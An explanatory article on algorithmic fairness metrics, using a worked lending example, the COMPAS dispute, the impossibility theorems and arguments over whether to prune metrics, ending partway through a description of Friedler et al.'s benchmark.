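# Fairness metrics: why there are so many, and whether new ones behave differently

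## What fairness metrics measure

A fairness metric is a number that summarises how unequally a decision system treats groups of people, or individuals. Lenders, employers and courts increasingly use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. A fairness metric lets an outsider compare how such a model treats, for example, women and men, or Black and white defendants. The idea is older than machine learning. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions, that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s.

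There are now dozens of fairness metrics. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) mentioned a forthcoming tutorial that counted 21. They advised researchers to add a new metric only if it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones. Other researchers hold that different metrics express different values, or that researchers should ask what a metric measures. Much of this disagreement is empirical, because it depends on whether the metrics rise and fall together. Following the evidence takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, nearly all of which fits into a table with four cells.

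### Decisions, outcomes and groups

Most of the research concerns binary classification, in which a model sorts each person into one of two classes. The two relevant facts about each person are the decision D that the system makes and the outcome Y that it is trying to predict, which nobody knows at the time. In lending, D = 1 means that the bank grants the loan and Y = 1 that the borrower repays it. In pretrial detention, D = 1 means that the judge detains the defendant and Y = 1 that police would rearrest the defendant after release. The model usually computes a score that estimates the probability that Y = 1, then assigns D = 1 to everyone whose score reaches a threshold.

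"Positive" means whichever outcome the analyst codes as 1. A positive decision is good for a loan applicant but bad for a defendant, so a higher rate of positive decisions can favour a group in one dataset and harm it in another.

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age by which an analyst groups people in order to assess fairness. Much of the literature works with just two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. Each group has a base rate, the share of its members for whom Y = 1, and a selection rate, the share who receive D = 1. The base rate describes the people, or at least the records that somebody kept about them. The selection rate describes the system. (Friedler and colleagues file their selection-rate metrics under "base rates", which can mislead anyone who comes to their paper from the rest of the literature.)

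Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 50 people would repay, a base rate of 0.50. In group B 30 would, a base rate of 0.30. The lender's model makes mistakes in both groups, and a confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates decisions against outcomes, has one cell for each way a decision can turn out:

| Cell | Meaning in the example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
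| True positives (TP) | gets the loan, would repay | 40 | 24 |
| False negatives (FN) | refused, would repay | 10 | 6 |
| False positives (FP) | gets the loan, would default | 10 | 14 |
| True negatives (TN) | refused, would default | 40 | 56 |

Every group metric in common use starts from counts like these. The rates differ mainly in their denominators. The selection rate divides by everyone in the group. The true positive rate and the false positive rate divide by the people who share an outcome. The true positive rate is the share who get a loan among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share who get one among those who would default. Precision and the false omission rate divide by the people who share a decision. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and the false omission rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

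| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | B minus A | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.20 | 0.097 | −0.103 | 0.48 |

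Precision is also called positive predictive value. It is easy to confuse with the true positive rate, and Friedler and colleagues list the two as synonyms at one point, but they have different denominators. Here, group B's true positive rate is 0.80 and its precision is 0.63.

The lender's model is fair by the standard of equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. It meets this standard exactly, since applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of a loan in either group, and applicants who would default have a 20% chance. Yet the lender approves 50 people from group A and only 38 from group B. Of those approved, 10 of the 50 from group A default, compared with 14 of the 38 from group B. Among refused applicants, group A has the higher error rate, as 10 of its 50 would have repaid, compared with 6 of the 62 from group B.

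None of this comes from a quirk of the numbers. Write b for a group's base rate, and a short identity connects the rates:

selection rate = b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate

For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and for group B 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. A model with no errors would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a wider gap of 0.20. Selecting each applicant by coin toss would produce no gap on average, but it would be useless. Precision also depends on the base rate, since it equals b × true positive rate divided by the selection rate. The example is an instance of a general theorem that no useful model can equalise all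 of these rates when base rates differ.

### Three families of group metrics

The denominators sort group metrics into three families, and Mitchell and colleagues organise the core of their catalogue in much the same way.

Selection-rate metrics compare how often each group receives the positive decision and ignore the outcome. Equal selection rates are called demographic parity or statistical parity. Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons for ignoring the outcome. It may be unobserved, the records may contain more error for one group than for another, or the records may be accurate but show a difference that is itself unjust. However, a metric that ignores the outcome can miss careless selection. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source software library, borrows an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in which a company hires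 the same share of two groups but chooses carefully from the first and carelessly from the second. The second group's hires then do worse at the job, and the group acquires a bad track record.

Error-rate metrics compare people who share an outcome. They include equalized odds and a looser metric, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Mitchell and colleagues associate this family with the perspective of the people the system evaluates. A defendant who would not reoffend wants the same chance of release as any other defendant who would not, and equal false positive rates provide that.

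Predictive-value metrics compare people who received the same decision. Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups. A stricter requirement, which Mitchell and colleagues call sufficiency, also requires equal false omission rates. These metrics are closer to the decision-maker's point of view, because a loan officer or judge knows the prediction but not the outcome when deciding.

The families also need different data. Anyone who can see the decisions can compute selection rates. A bank can compute precision from the loans it granted, because it learns who repaid. The other three rates in the table require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank can't observe because it never lent to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Error-rate comparisons on lending data therefore either include only people who got loans or rely on a guess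 about whether the others would have repaid.

A few metrics fit none of the families neatly. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, and in the example it is equal, at 80 correct decisions out of 100 in each group. Treatment equality, which Mitchell and colleagues take from work by Berk and others, compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. That ratio is 10/10 = 1 in group A and 6/14 = 0.43 in group B, a large disparity even though both error rates are the same in the two groups. Other metrics use the score itself instead of the yes-or-no decision. Calibration within groups, for instance, means that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in each group.

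Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, whatever their group. To check it, somebody must first decide what makes two people similar. Two loan applicants, for example, might count as similar if they have almost the same income and debts.

### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Equalized odds and predictive parity are conditions that a model either meets or fails to meet. A metric measures how far the model is from meeting such a condition, either as the difference between two groups' rates, where 0 means equality, or as their ratio, where 1 means equality. Both can be calculated for any rate in the table. For selection rates, the difference is called the statistical parity difference, 0.12 in the example, and the ratio is called the disparate impact ratio, 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Friedler and colleagues abbreviate the ratio as DI and report the difference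 in a rescaled form called CV, which is 1 minus the amount by which the advantaged group's selection rate exceeds the disadvantaged group's. Equality is therefore 1 on both measures, and the lender's CV is 0.88. The same model can look better or worse depending on whether the ratio or the difference is used.

Two papers can also report different numbers under the same metric name because of smaller differences in convention. Friedler and colleagues keep the sign of the difference in selection rates, so a reader can see which group has the higher rate. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, which discards the direction. With more than two groups, Friedler and colleagues either pool all the disadvantaged groups into one or compare each with the advantaged group and average the results, whereas Fairlearn compares only the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Equalized odds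 involves two rates, so Fairlearn computes the gap in each and reports the larger.

Judging a metric's value "fair" or "unfair" requires a cut-off. The best known is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), set out in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender in the example were an employer choosing among job applicants, its ratio of 0.76 would fall below the 0.8 cut-off.

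It would not necessarily fail in law. Under the same paragraph of the Guidelines, a larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about 9% of the time, so the gap would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

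Machine-learning papers often use the 0.8 threshold without its legal context. Fairlearn's documentation criticizes this practice, describing the rule as a threshold for preliminary evidence in one area of US law, where a court would still ask what caused the gap, and stating that it has no validity elsewhere. A ratio of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that a credit or recidivism model has passed any meaningful test.

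The rule's standing in US employment law has also weakened. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9 opinion that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then issued an interim rule that strikes references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims over disparate impact, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has been moving to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Researchers will probably keep using 0.8 as a convention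 in their code.

### Correlation between metrics

Most of the evidence on whether fairness metrics agree is correlational. An experimenter trains a set of models using different algorithms, settings, or random portions of the data. They then compute two metrics for each model and check whether models with a high value on one tend to have a high value on the other.

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how close the points come to a straight line. If model i has the value xᵢ on one metric and yᵢ on the other, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

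r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, where the model with the lowest value gets rank 1, the next lowest gets rank 2, and so on. It is 1 whenever both metrics put the models in the same order, even if the gaps between values differ.

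If five models have statistical parity differences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30, and gaps in true positive rate of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, both metrics rank them in the same order, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is about 0.85, because the last model, at 0.30, lies far from the trend of the other four. Spearman is the natural choice for checking whether the same model is fairest by both metrics. Pearson also depends on how far apart the models are, so one outlier can change it considerably. Friedler and colleagues used a third method, the Stahel-Donoho estimator, which gives outliers less weight.

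A correlation near −1 between a difference metric and the disparate impact ratio indicates agreement, because the difference rises from 0 and the ratio falls from 1 as the gap between two groups grows. If some models favour one group and some the other, correlating signed gaps can give a different result from correlating absolute gaps.

Metrics can be highly correlated and still disagree sharply about a single model, as the lender example shows. Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that it refuses five more members of group B who would have repaid. Group B now has 19 true positives and 11 false negatives. The gap in selection rates grows from 0.12 to 0.17, the gap in true positive rates from 0 to 0.17, and the gap in precision from 0.17 to 0.22. These three gaps grow together, even though the first model had no gap in true positive rates and clear gaps in the other two.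 The gap in false omission rates shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, which makes the second model fairer on that metric, because the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is now closer in the two groups.

A correlation also depends on the set of models used to compute it. If the models all differ in the way these two do, selection rates and true positive rates will look almost interchangeable. If they all satisfy equalized odds and differ only in accuracy, the gap in true positive rates would stay at 0 while the gap in selection rates varied, so the correlation would be undefined.

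### The datasets that recur

The same few public datasets supply the models in study after study. The sizes below are those that Friedler and colleagues report.

- **Adult income** holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; the sensitive attributes are race and sex.
- **German credit** describes 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, with age and sex as the sensitive attributes.
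- **COMPAS** covers 6,167 people from Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-assessment tool of that name had scored, and the task is to predict whether police arrested them again within two years; the news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016, and the sensitive attributes are race and sex.

Some of the disparity depends on analysts' choices. The German data are usually split into "young" and "old" at age 25 because Kamiran and Calders found in 2009 that this cutoff allowed the most discrimination. The COMPAS outcome is a new arrest, which is a poor proxy for a new crime wherever police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. This problem affects error rates computed on the COMPAS data, but not selection rates.

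## Why there are so many metrics, and the case for keeping them

### Rival definitions of a fair test

Most of the group metrics researchers now compute on COMPAS or the Adult data are about fifty years old. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces them to American psychologists who studied school and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act outlawed discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and people soon asked whether these tests discriminated on those grounds.

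T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, offered a formal answer in 1966 and 1968. Take a single regression line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased for a group if the line's predictions for its members are consistently too high or too low. Cleary tried this on the SAT at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias between Black and white students. (Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.)

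Robert Thorndike and others objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still produce different rates of false positives and false negatives in groups with different base rates. In 1971 Thorndike proposed judging how an institution uses the scores. His criterion requires the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group.

Richard Darlington showed in the same year that the two definitions conflict. He restated both as limits on how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership, and added two more definitions. In the table, A is group membership, R is the test score, Y is later performance, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The last column uses illustrative values of 0.2 for ρ(A,Y) and 0.5 for ρ(R,Y).

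| Criterion | Fair value of ρ(A,R) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| Darlington's fourth | 0 | 0 |

By Cleary's criterion, the worse a test predicts performance, the more its scores may differ between groups and still count as fair. Darlington's third criterion allows a smaller difference as prediction gets worse. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group membership is uncorrelated with performance. Computer scientists found much the same two conditions 45 years later.

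More definitions followed quickly, and several are identical to metrics in use today. The lender from the worked example gets conflicting results from them:

| Early definition | What must be equal | Modern name | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington's fourth (1971) | Selection rate | Demographic parity | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Thorndike (1971) | People selected / people who would succeed | None in common use | 1.00 | 1.27 |
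| Cole (1973) | True positive rate | Equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linn (1973) | Precision | Predictive parity | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | True positive and true negative rates | Equalized odds | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |

The lender satisfies Cole's definition and equalized odds but fails the other three. The failures disadvantage different groups, because group B gets fewer loans per applicant than group A but more loans per applicant who would repay.

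In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to test fairness. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research into quantitative definitions of it then seems to have stopped, partly because it was unclear when to prefer one competing definition over another, and partly because researchers had lost touch with the practical needs of politics and the law. By then, several researchers had concluded that statistics could not settle which definition to use. Thorndike and Linn both wrote that a criterion of fairness carries a value judgement. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the criteria with an explicit calculation of social utility. In 2001 Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, looked back on some thirty years of research and found no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

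One more modest line of work, differential item functioning, survived. It checks whether people of the same ability are equally likely to answer a given test question correctly, whatever their group. Test designers still use it, perhaps because they can act on a bad result by looking for the cause and dropping the question if necessary. Congress settled one of the larger value questions by law. From 1981 the US Employment Service had ranked job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice.

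### The COMPAS dispute

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in earnest about forty years after psychologists dropped it. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) plotted the papers cited in their survey by year and found a clear rise starting in 2016 and 2017. The rise coincided with a public argument over COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool whose Florida data became a standard benchmark.

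ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data and method. Reporters matched defendants' scores with later arrest records, treated every medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest, and counted the errors. Their tables include 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
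| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The second row means that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, now called equivant, replied by pointing to the bottom row. Black and white defendants whom the tool classed as higher-risk were rearrested at roughly the same rate, which is predictive parity. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. In their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues relied on calibration, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate.

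The parties also argued about sampling and regression models, and ProPublica defended some of its choices in a *Technical Response to Northpointe*. But the main disagreement could have arisen even if neither side had made a mistake. Chouldechova (2017) analyzed the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and confirmed both sides' findings. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs.

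### Counting the metrics

The tutorial with 21 definitions that Friedler and colleagues mentioned, Narayanan's *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), dates from this period. Narayanan described the growing number of definitions as an attempt to make technical sense of a complex and shifting social understanding of fairness. A debate that looks mathematical is therefore partly about values and politics. According to notes on the tutorial with the same title (2019), Narayanan used COMPAS as an example. Its scores are unbiased in the statistician's sense, meaning they are right on average, but only as predictions of rearrest, which is different from reoffending.

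*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) applied twenty definitions to a single case study, which counted as fair under some of them and unfair under others.

Programmers have since implemented well over twenty metrics. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, counted 45 in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, and 16 each in Fairlearn and a third library, Fairkit-learn. Most researchers use far fewer. Majumder and colleagues reviewed 60 papers from the preceding three years and found 13 that used more than five metrics.

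Some of this growth comes from different ideas of fairness. Someone who wants equal selection rates and someone who wants equal precision disagree about what a lender owes its applicants, and the two demands are not mathematically equivalent. Much of the rest comes from comparing the same rates across groups in different ways, which adds metrics without adding new ideas about fairness. The five rates in the lender example become ten metrics when an analyst takes each as a difference and as a ratio, and thirty with three ways of handling more than two groups.

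The list that Majumder and colleagues drew from AIF360 looks much like this. It contains 26 metrics that score a model's decisions. Ten of them come from five error rates, each written once as a difference and once as a ratio. The difference in true positive rates and the difference in false negative rates have separate entries, although they are the same number with the sign reversed, because the two rates always add to 1. Nine more come from three formulas for how unevenly a model spreads benefits, each calculated over individuals, between two groups and between all groups. One of those formulas, the coefficient of variation, is twice the square root of another, the generalized entropy index, so the two always rank models in the same order.

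A single metric can also have several names. Chouldechova notes that statistical parity is sometimes called "equal acceptance rates" or "group fairness", and that other writers use those terms for different things. Mitchell and colleagues call the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent".

So the number of metrics is poor evidence for either side. Forty-five entries in a toolkit don't represent 45 different views of fairness, and whether cutting the list to ten would remove anything important depends on which ten remain.

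### Different people and different harms

Pluralists hold that the substantive differences between metrics are worth keeping because people have different stakes in the same decision. In the COMPAS case, defendants have reason to care about false positives, and judges about precision. A neighbor of a defendant who would reoffend may worry more about false negatives.

Chouldechova showed how one of these metrics, the false positive rate, translates directly into harm. Suppose a court gives everyone in the high-risk class a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. The average penalty for people who would not reoffend then differs between two groups by the gap in their false positive rates times the difference between the penalties. At the rates in ProPublica's table, if a higher-risk label meant 100 extra days in custody, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 21 more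 days on average than white defendants with no new arrest. A lawyer for those Black defendants has good reason to look at the false positive rate and little reason to care about precision.

The relevant error changes when a high score brings help. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a high school that predicts which students will fail ninth grade so that it can offer them tutoring. A false negative is a struggling student who misses out on that help. Administrators might want equal false negative rates for privileged and underprivileged students, and also equal numbers of each in the programme. Chouldechova considers statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of recidivism.

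Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue generally against pruning metrics on this basis. They treat each metric as the formal version of some group's understanding of fairness, so deleting metrics until the rest are consistent removes some group's view from the evaluation. For example, if developers optimise only precision and the false negative rate, people who care about false positives go unrepresented. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour equity (rewards in proportion to contribution), while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need, especially within their own group. They also borrow Isaiah Berlin's idea that two values can conflict and both still be valid.

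They also argue that conflicting metrics together give more information about fairness than any single formula. They draw on Wittgenstein's account of the word "game". Chess, football and tag have overlapping features, but no single feature is common to all games, so a definition based on one feature would leave some games out. If "fair" works the same way, each metric captures part of its meaning.

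There is also a practical argument for keeping many metrics. Dai and Xiao expect a model trained on several conflicting objectives to generalise better, because it cannot exploit the quirks of any one of them. There is little evidence that this holds for fairness. One of their main examples is a computer-vision experiment in which joint training helped a model label scenes and estimate depth, tasks very different from satisfying equalized odds and predictive parity.

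The case about values is much stronger, but it depends on somebody holding the view behind each metric. That is easy to believe of equal false positive rates, which ProPublica brought to public attention, but harder to believe of the between-group coefficient of variation. The argument justifies keeping a metric for each distinct idea of fairness, but not several formulas for the same idea.

### Why one model cannot equalise everything

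Pluralists can also cite Chouldechova's proof that, in most cases, no model can satisfy every reasonable metric at once. If such a model existed, nobody would have to choose between metrics, and a conflict between them would only show that the model was bad.

Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for its precision. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and false positives a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the true positives' share of the two combined, so the ratio of false positives to true positives is

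(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The lender's figures satisfy the equation. For group A, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, precision is 24/38, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 14/24, and the right-hand side is 0.3/0.7 × 14/24 × 0.8 = 0.20. Both results match the false positive rates in the table.

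Suppose the lender also wants equal precision. It can't change group B's base rate, which depends on the applicants, so it can change only the other terms. To raise precision in group B to 0.80 while keeping the false negative rate at 0.20, the lender needs a false positive rate of 0.3/0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086. It would have to approve 6 of the 70 would-be defaulters in group B instead of 14. It might manage that with better information, but would-be defaulters in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B, so the lender would achieve predictive parity but no longer satisfy equalized odds.

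The identity also explains a good part of the COMPAS dispute. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for the Black defendants in ProPublica's tables and 0.65 for the white defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91.

When predictive parity holds and base rates differ, the identity requires a gap in at least one error rate but doesn't determine which. Chouldechova therefore slightly overstates the case in calling the gaps in error rates a direct consequence of those two conditions. A tool with equal precision could also have had equal false positive rates if it had flagged a smaller share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Whoever designs a tool or sets its threshold still has choices to make about which people bear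 the errors.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, before anyone turns them into decisions. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
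- **Balance for the negative class:** people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

A few lines show why the conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the people who turn out positive and x that of the people who turn out negative. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

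The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For group A, with p = 0.5, the equation gives x = 1 − y. For group B, with p = 0.3, it gives x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means every future defaulter scores 0 and every future repayer scores 1.

That is perfect prediction, one of the theorem's two exceptions. The other is equal base rates, which make the two equations the same. Even then, the easy solution is to give everybody the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but gives a decision-maker no useful information. (For yes-or-no decisions, the arithmetic allows one more exception. A lender so cautious that it never approved a defaulter would have a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, and could still equalise its false negative rates.) The theorem applies to any way of assigning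 scores, including a human official's judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

### How much room approximate fairness leaves

Few people who run a real system would insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that the three conditions can all be nearly satisfied only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This result describes what must happen as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. Bell and colleagues examined the tolerances that people use in practice and found that they leave a fair amount of room to satisfy fairness conditions together.

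For example, suppose a more accurate lender approves 40 applicants from group A who repay and 5 who default, and 24 from group B who repay and 4 who default. The true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups. The false positive rate is 0.10 for A and 0.057 for B, and precision is 0.89 for A and 0.86 for B. All the gaps are below five percentage points, although the base rates are 20 points apart and the lender still rejects a fifth of the people who would repay.

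For false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy, Bell and colleagues derived a formula. Let γ be the gap that a user will tolerate on each metric and ε the gap in base rates. Of all the possible combinations of a false positive rate and a false negative rate, the share that a model could have while staying within tolerance on all three metrics is

4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a tolerance of 0.05 and base rates 0.20 apart, the share is 0.75. For precision, which is harder to handle, Bell and colleagues used a computer to count solutions on a grid of whole percentages. Loosening the tolerance from zero to ten points raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. Solutions were most common where base rates were close to each other and to 50%, and where precision was high.

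Their test on real data used five datasets, including Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Taiwanese loans and US census surveys, which gave 32 combinations of prediction task and sensitive attribute. For each combination, an optimiser searched for a selection of people that kept false positive rates, false negative rates and precision all within tolerance, while at least 30% of those selected were errors. It succeeded for some selection size in 29 of the 32. Feasibility did not depend only on the size of the gap in base rates. Predicting long commutes across racial groups was feasible with a gap of 21 points, because the base rates lay between 49% and 69%. Predicting German exam results for rural and urban students was not feasible with a gap of 18 points, where the base rates were 27% and 9%.

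However, the optimiser used everyone's actual outcomes, which a lender doesn't know in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable set of decisions exists, but leaves open whether anyone could train a model to make them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the search for such models as the next step.

The tolerances are also differences, and a difference of a few points can be a large ratio when the rates are low. The more accurate lender's false positive rates are only 4.3 points apart, but one is 57% of the other. Its selection rates, which were not among the metrics in the experiment, are 0.45 and 0.28. That 17-point gap is wider than the original lender's 12-point gap, so the model that nearly reconciles the other three metrics is further from demographic parity.

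Even so, the finding matters for the pluralist position, and Dai and Xiao cite it in support. Conflicting metrics would be of little use as targets if improving one always made another much worse. If models can come close to satisfying several at once, developers can use all of them as targets and argue about how large a gap to accept on each.

### Letting stakeholders set the weights

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) turns this into a procedure that generates eight metrics from three choices with two options each.

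| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | Individuals, in matched pairs | Groups, by their averages |
| What to make of existing disparities | They reflect legitimate differences in merit, so compare only people of similar estimated merit ("infra-marginal") | They reflect systemic disadvantage, so don't excuse them on grounds of merit ("intersectional") |
| Whose predictions count | Everyone's | Only those of people whose true outcome is positive |

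Every metric has the same form, an average of ratios or a ratio of averages, where 1 means parity, so that people without statistical training can compare them. People with a stake in the system then weight each metric and accuracy, and training optimises the weighted combination. Rahman and colleagues tried the method on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets and a health-care dataset, and worked through case studies in the courts and in medicine.

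The second row of the table presents the most political choice. Rahman and colleagues associate the merit-based option with conservative views and the other with progressive ones, and they deliberately include both. A complaint about Apple's credit card inspired the merit-based metrics. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a credit limit ten times his wife's, although their finances were similar. To detect that kind of unfairness, an analyst estimates each person's merit from a few features that seem fair to use, such as assets and credit score, and then compares people with similar estimates. Someone has to choose those features, and a critic who thinks credit scores already reflect discrimination will reject a comparison that uses them.

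Weights make the compromise visible, which is better than a developer silently choosing one metric, but they don't guarantee that anyone will like the result. In 1971 Darlington warned that a compromise between rival criteria "may end up satisfying nobody", and a model with a good total score can still do badly on a metric with a small weight. The scheme also relies on the eight metrics differing in practice as well as in definition. If two of them rise and fall together from model to model, a stakeholder who weights both counts one concern twice.

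## The case for admitting only metrics that behave differently: Friedler et al.'s study

Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness metrics rise and fall together even though their definitions differ. They discovered this while studying a different problem. Over the previous ten years, researchers had published many algorithms for making decisions both accurate and fair, but few employers, courts or lenders had adopted them. Friedler and colleagues thought this was mainly because the algorithms were hard to compare. Research teams prepared the same data in different ways and often reported only one or two metrics, so a better score could come from a better algorithm, easier data or a more favourable metric.

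Friedler et al. built an open benchmark that runs every algorithm on the same data, split the same way into training and test sets, and computes the same metrics for each run. Having the same metrics for every run also let them see which ones were correlated.

### The benchmark

| Dataset | People | What the models predict | Sensitive attribute in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion after an exam | Race |
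| Adult income | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 | Race |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex |
| ProPublica recidivism | 6,167 | New arrest within two years | Race |
| ProPublica violent recidivism | 4,010 | New arrest for a violent crime within two years | Race |

Both ProPublica datasets come from the COMPAS records. Adult shrinks to 30,162 people once the 2,399 records with missing values are gone.

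The Ricci dataset comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters. A combined score of at least 70 earned promotion, and the models try to predict who got it. The outcome they predict is therefore itself a disputed decision. A model that learns the 70-point threshold makes no errors in any group, so it looks fair on every error-rate metric. Any disparity in the exam appears only in the selection rates.

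Four of the algorithms try to make decisions fairer:

- Calders and Verwer's method (2010) trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group, measures the difference in selection rates, adjusts the estimated probabilities slightly to shrink it, and retrains.
- Feldman and colleagues' method (2015) alters the data before training. It shifts the values of each attribute until their distribution is the same in every group, and leaves the outcomes alone.
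- Kamishima and colleagues' method (2012) adds a penalty for unfairness to logistic regression.
- Zafar and colleagues' method (2017) maximises accuracy under a limit on the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the model's output, or gives up a set amount of accuracy to make that covariance as small as possible.

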